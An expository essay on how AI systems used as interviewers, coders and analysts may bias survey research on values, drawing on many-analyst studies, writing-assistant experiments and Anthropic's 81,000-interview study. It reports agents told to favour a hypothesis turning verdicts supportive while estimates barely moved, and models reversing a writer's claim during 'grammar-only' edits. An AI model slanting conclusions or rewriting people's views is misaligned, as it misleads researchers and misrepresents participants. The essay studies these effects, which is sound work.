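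An AI's consistency is most useful when the category is somewhat arbitrary. Two careful people may draw the line between "duty" and "loyalty" in different places, and if one codes the interviews from the north and the other codes those from the south, the regions will seem to differ. One AI with fixed instructions draws the line in the same place for both regions, provided it understands them equally well.

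The AI also has the advantage of being able to code all 80,000 interviews, but this matters less than it seems. People can't practically read that many closely, but they can code a random sample. If they coded 1,000 transcripts without error, their figure for religion would typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points from sampling alone, compared with 4 for the AI in the example at the start of this section. Any bias in their coding would add to their error.

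## How one AI analyst affects the conclusions

Once researchers have turned the answers into numbers, an analyst chooses which questions to combine into a scale, which people or countries to leave out, which statistical model to fit, and what result would count as support for a hypothesis. Researchers call a complete set of these choices a specification.

A defensible choice between items for a scale can be enough to reverse a result. Suppose a survey asks whether the government should provide health care, support old people and reduce income differences. In country A, 90%, 90% and 40% of people agree, and in country B, 80%, 80% and 70%. An analyst who averages all three items finds more support for social policy in country B (77% against 73%). An analyst who treats income differences as a separate subject and averages only the other two items finds more support in country A (90% against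 80%).

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) measured how far human analysts differ. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and their choices of method explained very little of the variation. However, some of the teams were answering different questions. As Engzell (2023) points out in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, the study tested several hypotheses, because the data had two main measures of immigration and six of support for social policy.

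A single team would have published only its own estimate, and readers would not have known how much that estimate depended on the team's choices. If one AI system analyzed the data in every study and always chose the same specification, the disagreement would vanish, but the specification would be no more correct, and every study would share any bias in it.

### Forty AI analyses of the immigration data

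*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI analysts make the same choices every time. The researchers gave the immigration question and data to two coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run their own programs. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs. In each run it wrote a plan, carried it out and gave a verdict on the hypothesis.

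The table compares these runs with 20 randomly drawn human teams. The last row uses the verdicts of 72 human teams. The similarity score is the number of choices two specifications share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average specifications per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Typical similarity of two specifications (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
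| Estimates whose 95% interval includes zero | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Verdicts that the data support the hypothesis | 11% | 10% | 15% |

Neither agent settled on one method. Claude Code tried nearly three times as many specifications as Codex, and its specifications varied about as much as the human teams' did. Codex matched the human teams in the number of specifications, but its specifications were much more alike than theirs. Alizadeh and colleagues' description of Codex as matching human diversity is therefore true only of the number.

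Both agents' estimates were also broadly close to the human teams'. Neither agent's estimates differed detectably from the human ones on support for jobs, unemployment benefits and smaller income differences. Claude Code's estimates were more tightly bunched than the human teams' on housing and health, and Codex's differed from the human teams' on old-age support.

The two agents made some of the same choices. Their specifications resembled each other's (similarity of 0.55) more than the human teams' (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex). Both agents adjusted for national income per person in every specification, while the human teams did so in about 8% of theirs. Both agents rarely included Eastern Europe. The prompt may have encouraged these choices, since it listed national income among the key variables and included an instruction to focus on advanced welfare states.

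The habit that matters most for research on values is how the agents build the composite scale, which combines several of the six policy questions into one score. This scale was the only outcome on which both agents' estimates differed detectably from the human ones, and they differed in the same direction. The gap was 0.38 for Claude Code and 0.35 for Codex, on a measure where 0 means the sets of estimates are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that both agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions, while human teams chose questions to fit their theories. About 24% of the human specifications used factor analysis or a similar technique to test which questions belonged together, but none of the agents' specifications did.

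This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by giving the agents a human team's scale. If it is right, it affects a central step in values research, which usually measures concepts such as traditionalism or trust with composite scales. Two agents from competing companies could then agree on a result because they built the scale the same way.

### Instructions that change the verdict

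Alizadeh and colleagues also ran each agent 20 times with an added instruction to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". Claude Code then favored the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20 without the instruction. But its estimates hardly changed. The share that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. Codex favored the hypothesis in 5 runs, up from 3.

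Many of Claude Code's original plans included a demanding rule, such as requiring a significant negative effect on at least four of the six policy questions. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to plans without such a rule, but the number of those plans rose only from 9 to 12. At least 6 of the 8 runs that still had a rule also found support, compared with none of the 11 in the original condition. Writing down a rule therefore gave little protection when the instruction favored one answer.

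An organization that uses one prompt for all its studies could introduce the same biased interpretation into many of them. Checking the estimates would not reveal the bias, because the estimates themselves would look normal.

Telling an agent what to believe had less effect in this experiment. When the prompt described the analyst as someone who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, neither agent's average estimate changed detectably. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) did find an effect on the same question in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. Their agents each fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs obtained almost the same results in the first round, but their results diverged as they searched, and their choice of a final model widened the gap. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run,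 which would hide a biased choice among them. The longer search in Miao, Pritchard and Zou's study may also have given beliefs more opportunity to affect the results.

Researchers disagree about whether human analysts' beliefs affected their results in these data. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reported that they did. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) traced that result to a coding error that had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams. With the error corrected, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Comparing AI agents with these analysts therefore cannot show that the agents resist a bias that affects people.

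Other data confirm that instructions to look for support can change conclusions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports about 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets, run with four models. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. Explicitly encouraging the agents to search for a supportive result raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points over the most skeptical prompt. A separate AI auditor removed many of the worst analyses, but some of the effect remained.

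### Habits that differ between models

The immigration study covers one question, one dataset and two agents, and the agents reacted so differently to instructions that neither is a good basis for predicting how a third would behave. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) shows that an AI analyst can have much stronger habits. In that study, 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a large American investment fund.

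One hypothesis was about whether trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it had grown by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen by about 4.6% a year. Of the 150 Claude agents, 60 counted shares. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, 34 counted shares. Someone who used only Codex would have seen nearly all the agents agree that volume was falling, and might not have learned that the answer depended on the measure.

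Two models from the same company also differed in how they measured market efficiency. Of the agents running Anthropic's Sonnet model, 87% chose one standard statistic, while all of those running Opus chose another. All 150 agents estimated change by fitting a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar hypotheses had used relative changes. The agents had been asked for an average change per year, which may be part of the reason.

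Repeating an analysis with the same model reveals the choices that vary from run to run, but not the ones the model makes nearly every time. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) therefore recommends using models from at least two providers. Using two providers would have exposed the dispute over trading volume, but might not have exposed the composite scale that Claude Code and Codex seem to have built in similar ways.

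### Monocultures of knowing

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett made a broader argument about AI and scientific diversity in *Nature* in 2024, which *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) outlines. Messeri and Crockett distinguish a monoculture of knowers, where scientists share similar backgrounds and views, from a monoculture of knowing, where they study the world in similar ways. They expect AI to favor quantitative methods that are easy to reuse on a large scale, and warn that such methods "strip out the contextual sensitivity and local details" needed for deep understanding.

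Developers also build assumptions into every tool, and users may not notice them once the tool is standard. Researchers may then believe they are exploring every reasonable approach when they are exploring only those the tool handles well. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of exploratory breadth.

Losing diversity does no harm if everyone converges on the best method. Fazelpour and colleagues built a simulation to find out when convergence helps and when it hurts. Each of 100 simulated researchers makes 20 yes-or-no choices of method, and a score measures how well the choices work together. In the main version, the value of each choice depends on nine others. For example, counting how often people mention family might work well if interviewers asked everyone an open question, but badly if they asked only some people about family.

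In each round, a researcher has a 10% chance of looking at colleagues' methods and copying the most successful one, if it is an improvement. Otherwise the researcher either tries changing one choice within their expertise or asks an AI system. The AI can advise on only 10 of the 20 choices. In its basic form, it gives everyone the same advice, which is to copy the most successful researcher on those 10 choices.

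This AI reduced the diversity of methods by about 25% on average. It still improved the final results when researchers consulted it only moderately often and the ten choices it advised on were largely independent of the other ten. When the two sets of choices depended more on each other, it helped little at best, and frequent use made the results worse. Advice that had worked for the most successful researcher often failed for others, who had made different choices among the other ten.

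The AI's early benefits could also be misleading. It sped up progress at first, whether researchers' expertise covered 5 of the 20 choices or 15. By the end, the communities with narrow expertise had kept a small gain, but those with broad expertise often did worse than they would have without AI, because they had settled too soon on a fairly good method.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, having the AI copy a random researcher from the top tenth, helped only when the two halves of the problem were largely separate. In the second, the AI recommended the single change that would most improve a particular researcher's method. This helped under a much wider range of conditions, and at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased diversity.

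The simulation assumes that the basic AI gives everyone the same advice, so it shows the effects of uniform advice but doesn't test whether real systems give it. The experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues suggests that real systems are less uniform, at least from one run to the next. The simulated researchers also know at once whether a change has improved their method, so bad advice wastes only one round. Researchers who study values have no score that would show them a scale was mismeasuring half the population, so a bad method could stay in use for years. The personalized AI also has an unrealistic advantage, because it has exact information about how well each possible change would work.

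### One model as interviewer, coder and analyst

A research team could use the same model to interview people, code the transcripts and analyze the results. There are reasons to treat agreement among the three stages as weak evidence, even though it might make the findings look well supported. These reasons come from argument rather than experiment.

The AI interviewer in the earlier example interprets remarks about duty as religious. When a man says he visits his mother every Sunday out of duty, it asks about his faith, and he answers politely that he went to church as a boy. When the same model codes the transcript, it again interprets "duty" as religious, notices the mention of church and marks the man as religious. In the analysis, it finds that duty, churchgoing and family visits tend to occur together, and combines them into a scale of religious commitment. Each stage seems to confirm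 the one before, but all of them depend on the same interpretation of "duty".

A separate coder might recognize that the man was talking about his family, but only a second interviewer could find out what he would have said if nobody had asked about faith.

A coder's agreement with the interviewer is weaker evidence the more often the coder would also agree with a mistake. In an invented example, the interviewer's reading of a remark is as likely to be right as wrong, and an independent coder agrees with 90% of correct readings and 30% of wrong ones. The coder's agreement then raises the probability that the reading is right from 50% to 75%. If the coder is the same model as the interviewer, it might agree with 95% of correct readings and 80% of wrong ones, so its agreement would raise the probability only to 54%. Researchers would have to measure the real rates.

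The usual check on a scale can fail in a similar way. Researchers often use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when the items of a scale are more strongly correlated. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r,

alpha = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With four items and a correlation of 0.3 between them, alpha is 0.63, which is below the 0.7 that many researchers look for. If a model misreads the same people as religious on all four items, the correlation might rise to 0.6 and alpha to 0.86, so the misreading would make the scale look more reliable.

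Errors from the three stages may also add up. If each stage independently shifts the result by about 0.2 points, the typical total is about 0.35 points because the shifts partly cancel. If all three shifts go in the same direction, the total is 0.6 points. A model's errors at different stages could offset one another, but using the same model at every stage is no reason to expect that they will.

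A human researcher who does all three jobs alone can make the same mistakes, but a second researcher is less likely to repeat them than a second copy of the same model is.

The closest evidence comes from Gao and Xiao, though their agents analyzed data rather than interviewing people. After the agents reviewed one another's work, their estimates were about as far apart as before. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports, and many changed their methods, apparently by copying the reports. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these changes.

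AI reviewers did better when they had a definite standard to check against. In a later part of the study, Gao and Xiao had separate agents compare programs with written definitions and the raw data. The agents found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems. There is no such definition for what a man meant by "duty", so if a model codes his meaning wrongly, it is harder for the same model to detect the error.

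## How a shared error can make people's values look more alike

A shared error can distort a survey of values in two ways that are easy to confuse. A shift moves every answer by the same amount, like a scale that reads two kilograms too high, and doesn't change the differences between people. Compression pulls every answer toward the same point, so people look more alike than they are.

### Shift and compression

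If an AI shifts everyone's answers by the same amount, the differences between groups stay the same, except near the ends of a scale, where some answers can't move the full amount. Suppose that on a 7-point question, half of one group would answer 3 and half 5, while half of another group would answer 5 and half 7. The true averages are 4 and 6. An AI that adds one point to every answer below 7 raises the averages to 5 and 6.5, because answers of 7 can't go higher, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 2 points to 1.5.

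Compression needs a different equation. Suppose the AI has a default, meaning the answer it would tend to record if a person told it nothing, and that each result is a weighted average of the person's view and this default:

measured = (1 − λ) × true + λ × default

The weight λ is the strength of the pull. At 0 the AI records people's views as they are, and at 1 it records the default for everyone. Subtracting one group's average from another's cancels the default and leaves (1 − λ) times the true gap. Multiplying every view by (1 − λ) multiplies the variance by (1 − λ)², and adding a constant doesn't change it.

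In this example, two equally large groups have true averages of 2 and 6, the default is 5, and λ is 0.25. The lower group's measured average is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 5, or 2.75. The table compares this pull toward the default with a constant shift of 0.25 points.

| | Lower group | Higher group | Gap | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True views | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Shift of 0.25 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
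| Pull toward 5 | 2.75 | 5.75 | 3.00 | 4.25 |

Both errors produce the same overall average, so we cannot tell from it which one occurred. Compression has also cut the gap by a quarter and the variance of people's views by 44%. If the AI's default had been 4, the overall average would have been exactly right, but the gap would still have fallen to 3.

Compression does less harm to rankings than to claims about the size of differences, such as the claim that people everywhere want much the same things. If λ is the same for everyone, the more religious of two countries still scores as more religious.

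But λ may vary, because the AI has less to fill in when a person states a firm view than when they answer vaguely. The default also need not lie in the middle of the scale. A default at the top would make a population look both more extreme and more alike.

### Where a pull could come from

An interviewer's follow-up questions could make people's answers more alike by leading everyone to the same considerations. Austin and colleagues found that an AI's questions changed which reasons people gave, but they did not report whether those reasons became more alike. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who wrote with an AI assistant that favored or criticized the subject covered a narrower set of topics than people who wrote alone. That assistant supplied opinions to include, so an interviewer that only asks questions should have a weaker effect.

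An AI interview can also bring out differences that a fixed questionnaire misses. Wuttke and colleagues combined their interviews on migration with all the migration questions from a large German election study. Some groups had similar scores on those questions, but the interviews showed that they thought about migration differently. The interviews opened with a broad question that let people choose where to begin.

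A fixed set of categories can erase a difference completely. Suppose 50% of people in one country talk about duty to their parents and 10% about enjoying time with their children, and in another country the figures are reversed. If the only category is "family", both countries score 60%. The oversized theme that absorbed a third of the labels in the Danish interviews could hide differences in this way. Human coders using the same category would also report 60% for both countries, so this kind of compression predates AI.

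Putting everyone's words into one vocabulary also makes their values look more alike. One person may describe a duty to honor and care for aging parents, and another may describe being close to a sister. If an AI translates or paraphrases both as "family is important to me", no later coder can recover the difference. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI writing suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. This is evidence of a shift in style, but people can express different values in the same style.

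The interviews from Cox's Bazar are a more direct example across cultures, because gpt-3.5-turbo's coding hid a difference in educational ambitions between the refugees and their hosts. The coding also showed a difference that the sociologists' codes did not, so its errors did not always make the groups look more alike. The study does not link the hidden difference to translation in particular.

Finally, an AI that scores answers may put too many of them near the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several studies have found AI evaluators avoiding extreme ratings. Almost all of that evidence comes from AI systems grading other software's output, such as summaries and dialogue.

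Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five recent models score 1,700 sentences from American news articles on scales running from left-wing to right-wing. Depending on the scale, the models placed 44% to 67% of the sentences in the middle third, while only 19% of the dataset's own labels were in the center. This difference may overstate any compression, because the labels describe the outlet that published a sentence, and a sentence from a left-wing outlet may express no political view. The instructions also told the models to use the midpoint when the evidence was mixed or missing.

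On film reviews, which people had rated one by one, the models used the middle of the scale slightly less often than the human raters did, so AI models don't compress scores toward the middle on every task. They seem to give more middle scores when a text reveals little about the quality being scored, which is common in interviews about values. Someone who never mentions tradition has not expressed a moderate view of it. If the instructions call for a midpoint whenever the evidence is unclear, an AI will give the same score to many people whose values differ.

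The numbering of the scale also matters. When Jo and colleagues had the models score online comments for toxicity on continuous scales, 47% to 52% of comments fell in the top third of a scale centered on zero, compared with 12% to 22% on a scale with no negative numbers. Across all their tasks, changing one feature of the scale moved about a fifth of the texts into a different third. Two surveys that use different scales could therefore find different amounts of disagreement in the same population.

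None of these studies estimates λ for an interview about values, so the 0.25 in the example is only an illustration.

### What AI-assisted writing does to expressed views

Experiments on writing assistants give the best measurements of how AI changes the expression of an opinion. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 1,501 British adults to write about political proposals. Each person rated a proposal, listed reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to write a second paragraph, which the person could edit. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved, and rated their impressions of the writer on 29 attributes.

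Both paragraphs described the same person's opinion on the same proposal, so a consistent difference between them was a change in how the writer came across. Ratings varied less on 22 of the 29 attributes when AI had helped. The standard deviation of the confidence ratings fell 15%, from 24.1 to 20.5 points on a 100-point scale. If all the variation had come from the writers, this would correspond to a λ of about 0.15. Some of it came from readers who disagreed about the same paragraph, so λ may have been higher.

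Writers who seemed less confident gained more, as the formula predicts when the default is high. Those whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident (at the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points, while those who already seemed confident (at the 90th) gained 2.6. Part of this difference may be due to chance, because a paragraph that happened to draw harsh readers would tend to be rated higher the next time anyway.

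AI assistance also made people seem more extreme in their politics, by 4.5 points. This is compatible with the narrower ratings on other attributes. If an AI moves people on each side of a debate toward that side's end of the scale, the two sides look further apart, though people on the same side may look more alike. The compression formula cannot describe this pattern because it has only one default, and the pattern would need one for each side.

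The distortion was larger when the AI had to supply more. It averaged about 10 points when the model had only a rating or a list of reasons, and 5 or 6 points when it had the person's full paragraph. By this reasoning, a summary of a long interview should distort less than one based on a few remarks. Switching models would have helped little, since all three distorted nearly every attribute in the same direction. Asking people to approve the text did not help much either, because writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

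Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a shift toward neutral positions instead. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave a random 55 of them access to an AI model. Among the 27 who had the AI write much of the essay, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. These heavy users felt that their essays were less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with their essays as the other participants.

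This result is weaker than it looks because the study randomly assigned access to the AI, but participants decided whether to rely on it. People with no strong opinion may have been the most willing to let the AI do the work, and their essays would then have been neutral anyway. Also, another AI model judged which essays were neutral, and 27 people is a small group.

The two studies may disagree because the models were given different information. Every model in the British experiment received the writer's position, but in the American one a person could ask for an essay without giving an opinion. If the model then wrote a balanced essay, the balance came from the model's own default.

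Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When the students revised their own drafts, they changed the meaning only slightly and in many different directions. The models changed it more, and mostly in the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the "persistent cons". A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar reversed this claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

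In both studies, the AI changed what a reader would conclude about people's views, but neither shows that the writers' own views changed. A survey that relied on such texts would measure a change in opinion that had not happened.

### Why a smaller spread does not prove compression

Suppose a survey switches from many human interviewers to one AI system and people's answers become less varied. The AI may have made different views look more alike. But differences between the human interviewers had also added variation to the answers, and using a single interviewer removes it, so the spread would shrink even if the AI recorded every view perfectly.

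Switching to one interviewer removes the interviewers' share of the total variance, ρ. When ρ is 0.01 to 0.03, the variance falls by 1% to 3%. Compression with a λ of only 0.015 would also remove 3%, so a drop this small is not evidence of compression. A drop of 20% or 40% would need another explanation. Compression is one possibility, but an AI that makes fewer random mistakes than people do would also reduce the spread.

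The effect can be much larger for regional averages. In the earlier example, ρ is 0.03 and the standard deviation of answers is 2, so interviewers add a variance of 0.12. If each region has its own interviewer, all of that variance goes into the differences between regions. Suppose the regions' true averages have a variance of 0.09. Ignoring sampling error, the human survey would show a variance of 0.21 between regions. A single AI with no compression would show the true variance of 0.09, so switching to it would make the regions look much more alike.

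The average gap between two large groups is a better guide. If interviewers are assigned to people at random, differences between interviewers don't change this gap on average, but compression narrows it.

Human interviewers can compress answers too, as the white interviewers in NORC's Memphis experiment did. An AI that made people more candid than such interviewers do would widen the measured gap between groups. Austin and colleagues ran the one experiment that measured how an AI's follow-up questions affected the extremity of ratings, and found that ratings moved slightly toward the ends of the scale. An AI interviewer could still compress answers, but no experiment has yet shown that this is the usual result.

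### How measured uniformity could become real

Survey results can influence the people they describe. Someone who reads that nearly everyone shares a certain value may adopt it, or may stop voicing a different one. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that AI summaries capture minority opinions less well than others, so a published report could make a view seem rarer than it is. If the people who hold it then kept quiet, the next survey would find even fewer of them, although none had changed their minds.

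Institutions could have the same effect without persuading anyone. A school system whose leaders believe all parents want the same thing may offer one kind of school, and children would then grow up with fewer differences. An AI developer might train its next model to reflect the values a survey reported. If that model conducted the next survey, the model's default would be close to the previous result.

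Researchers have already shown people the results of AI interviews. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants talked to an AI interviewer by voice about policies such as a $30 minimum wage. Some participants then saw a display of other people's predicted support, followed by a simulated decision that went against their own side. The researchers asked whether people trusted the decision, would abide by it and understood the other side. The answers do not show whether anyone's opinion moved toward the displayed majority.

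To illustrate what an error could add, suppose that after each survey everyone in the two earlier groups, at 2 and 6, moves a tenth of the way toward the published national average. The accurate surveys report the true average, while the AI surveys have a λ of 0.25 and a default of 5.

| Surveys published | True gap between groups | True average with accurate surveys | True average with AI surveys |
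|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 4.00 | 4.22 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 4.00 | 4.72 |

The gap closes equally fast with accurate surveys and with the AI surveys, because everyone moves toward a single published number in each case. Real convergence after a survey would therefore not prove that the survey was wrong. The error affects where people end up, since they meet at their own average of 4 with accurate surveys but drift toward the AI's default of 5 with the AI surveys.

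The result changes if people follow the published average of their own group. Accurate surveys then leave the gap at 4, but the AI survey reports averages of 2.75 and 5.75, and this error narrows the true gap to 3.9 after one survey. Both versions assume that people believe the results and that nothing else renews their differences, which is unrealistic over 50 surveys.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a related loop between AI systems and their users. In the paper's model, people tell an AI what they believe, and the AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own belief. People therefore count their own beliefs twice, become more confident and pass that confidence back to the AI.

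The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: the number of people, the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and the weight each person gives the AI's. If the product is above 1, the group settles on a false belief with growing confidence, and if it is below 1, the group finds the truth. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight to a very large group than to a few friends, which would make this threshold harder to reach. Their model concerns questions with a true answer, so it can suggest how people's values might converge but not whether those values would be mistaken.

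Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 artificial people and an AI authority, all played by the same small model. On one topic, the artificial people began in two camps and had almost identical beliefs after 200 rounds. Real people may be harder to sway. In records of real conversations with GPT models, the researchers found that the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out, though in some cases it grew over time. But these messages show what people wanted from the software, which can change while their values stay the same.

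Other experiments show that AI can change opinions themselves. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports on 2,582 people who wrote about social issues, some with an AI that suggested text favoring one side. The opinions of those who used the AI moved toward its position, both in their writing and in a survey afterwards, and most were unaware of its influence. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the study's journal publication in March 2026. The researchers biased the AI on purpose, so the same size of effect can't be assumed for an interviewer that tries to be neutral.

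Deliberate persuasion can bring people closer together, at least temporarily. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports two experiments with representative American samples in which AI chatbots reduced polarization over the war in Ukraine and immigration. In one, the reduction was 20 percentage points and lasted a month.

Distorted texts can also influence people who only read them. Röttger and colleagues recorded the opinions of about 8,000 new readers before and after they read a paragraph. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further toward the writer's position than paragraphs people wrote themselves. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had misrepresented the writer most, and undetectable where it had done so least. Because the paragraphs argued for both sides, this influence could push people's opinions apart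 as easily as bring them together.

Outside experiments, the most direct test of whether a shared AI error has passed into human judgment comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also made forecasts, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of that correlation would appear even if the models had no bias in common, because an error is the forecast minus the outcome, and a surprising outcome gives every forecaster a large error in the same direction.

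Spiro tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022. For each, he compared the website's combined human forecast shortly before the launch with the first one after February 1, 2023. The human forecasts had moved toward the models' forecasts, but this might be only because both were closer to the truth. After he allowed for the eventual outcome, the human forecasts had moved only about 2% of the way toward the models'. This could easily be chance (p = 0.36), and the 95% interval ran from 3% away from the models to 7% toward them. The human forecasts were also as spread out as before.

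The study therefore found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people, but it could easily have missed a small effect. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting it. The comparison covered only about the first two months after ChatGPT's launch, before the three models used for the forecasts were released, so nobody could have consulted them. Metaculus forecasters were more accurate than any of the models and had little reason to copy them. They also eventually learn whether their forecasts were right, while someone who adopts a value because a survey made it look normal never gets that kind of correction.

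## What the 81,000 Anthropic interviews can and cannot show

In one week of December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer about what they wanted from AI and what they feared. The interviewer was a version of Claude instructed to conduct interviews. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on 80,508 interviews with people in 159 countries, in 70 languages. Anthropic believes this is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever.

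The interviewer asked everyone the same set of questions and wrote its own follow-ups. It asked what people had last used a chatbot for, what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step toward that vision. It then asked whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their vision or values.

Claude also coded the answers. Following instructions for sorting text, it labeled each person's answers with one main hope and any number of concerns, and rated their overall sentiment toward AI from 1 to 7. The table shows the five most common hopes and concerns.

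| Main hope (one per person) | Share | Concern (any number) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Unreliability | 26.7% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Life management | 13.5% | Autonomy and agency | 21.9% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Cognitive atrophy | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Governance | 14.7% |

With 81,000 interviews, the margin of sampling error on any of these figures is about 0.3 percentage points. Larger uncertainties come from who took part and how Claude affected their answers.

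Particle.news' *Anthropic’s 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity* reports that Claude filtered 112,846 responses down to 80,508, removing 29% of them from the analysis. Anthropic says it removed people who did not answer the question about concerns. If some of them did not answer because nothing worried them, the published share of people without concerns, about 11%, is too low.

*What do you want from AI?*, an essay on the study, reports, citing the study's appendix, that 97.6% of people gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns. These figures don't measure how accurately Claude coded the answers. For an earlier study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations, Anthropic considered its classifiers satisfactory once people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of labels, according to that study's appendix. At about that level of agreement, false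 positives could make a concern held by 10% of people appear to be held by 26%.

### The probe for a larger hope

Many people began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible, many of them brought up family, leisure or money. In Anthropic's account, a wish to automate email "became, in actuality," a wish for more time with family.

On one reading, the probe revealed a deeper value. Few people want automated email for its own sake, and a good human interviewer would also ask what it was for. Some of the answers are too specific to look like attempts to please. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had let her cook with her mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. But Claude also chose the quotations, so they don't show how common such answers were.

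On the other reading, the probe produced the value. Asking for a larger hope implies that the first answer was too small, and time with family is an answer nobody will criticize. The probe also moves people from specific wishes to general ones, which are more alike. A lawyer who wants help with contracts and a programmer who wants help with code may give the same answer when asked why. Anthropic concludes that most of the hopes "collapse into an underlying desire" to live better, but the question encourages that result.

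One participant's transcript, posted online as *Interview with Claude* (2025), shows how this could happen. The participant wanted an assistant that would plan ahead without being asked. The interviewer called this "a compelling vision" and asked about the larger hope behind it. The participant listed more practical wishes, such as reminders, an updated calendar and automatic grocery orders. The interviewer then suggested that the deeper goal was to "free up mental bandwidth" for work that mattered, and asked whether that sounded right. The participant said yes. Anthropic's article describes about a third of all hopes as hopes for more time, money and "mental bandwidth".

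The participant went on to describe the strain of living with ADHD, so the interviewer may have understood them well. But NORC's experiment found that people tend to accept a chatbot's reading of what they said, so the "yes" is weak evidence. One transcript also can't show how often the interviewer, rather than the participant, supplied the larger hope. The transcripts contain answers from before and after the probe, so Anthropic could count how many people changed theirs. The count would measure the size of the effect but would not show which reading is right.

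The wording of the main question may also have favored private hopes. In this transcript and in *anthropic research subject #80,508*, which another participant posted, the interviewer asked what people would choose if AI could help them with anything "in your life". Claude classified 9.4% of people's main hopes as societal transformation, such as curing diseases or reducing poverty. That share may be low because people care more about their own lives, or because the wording led them to talk about their own lives.

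### One hope per person, but any number of concerns

If a participant wanted to learn programming, earn more and see more of their children, Claude had to choose one of these hopes. Choosing one can show what matters most to people, which a list of everything they mention would not. But the participants did not make the choice themselves, and a model that favored one kind of hope would do so in every mixed case.

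A second set of classifiers, which recorded whether people discussed certain benefits and harms anywhere in the interview, shows how much the choice matters. Learning was the main hope of 8.4% of people, eighth of nine, but 33% mentioned it as a benefit. "Time freedom" was the main hope of 11.1%, but half mentioned saving time.

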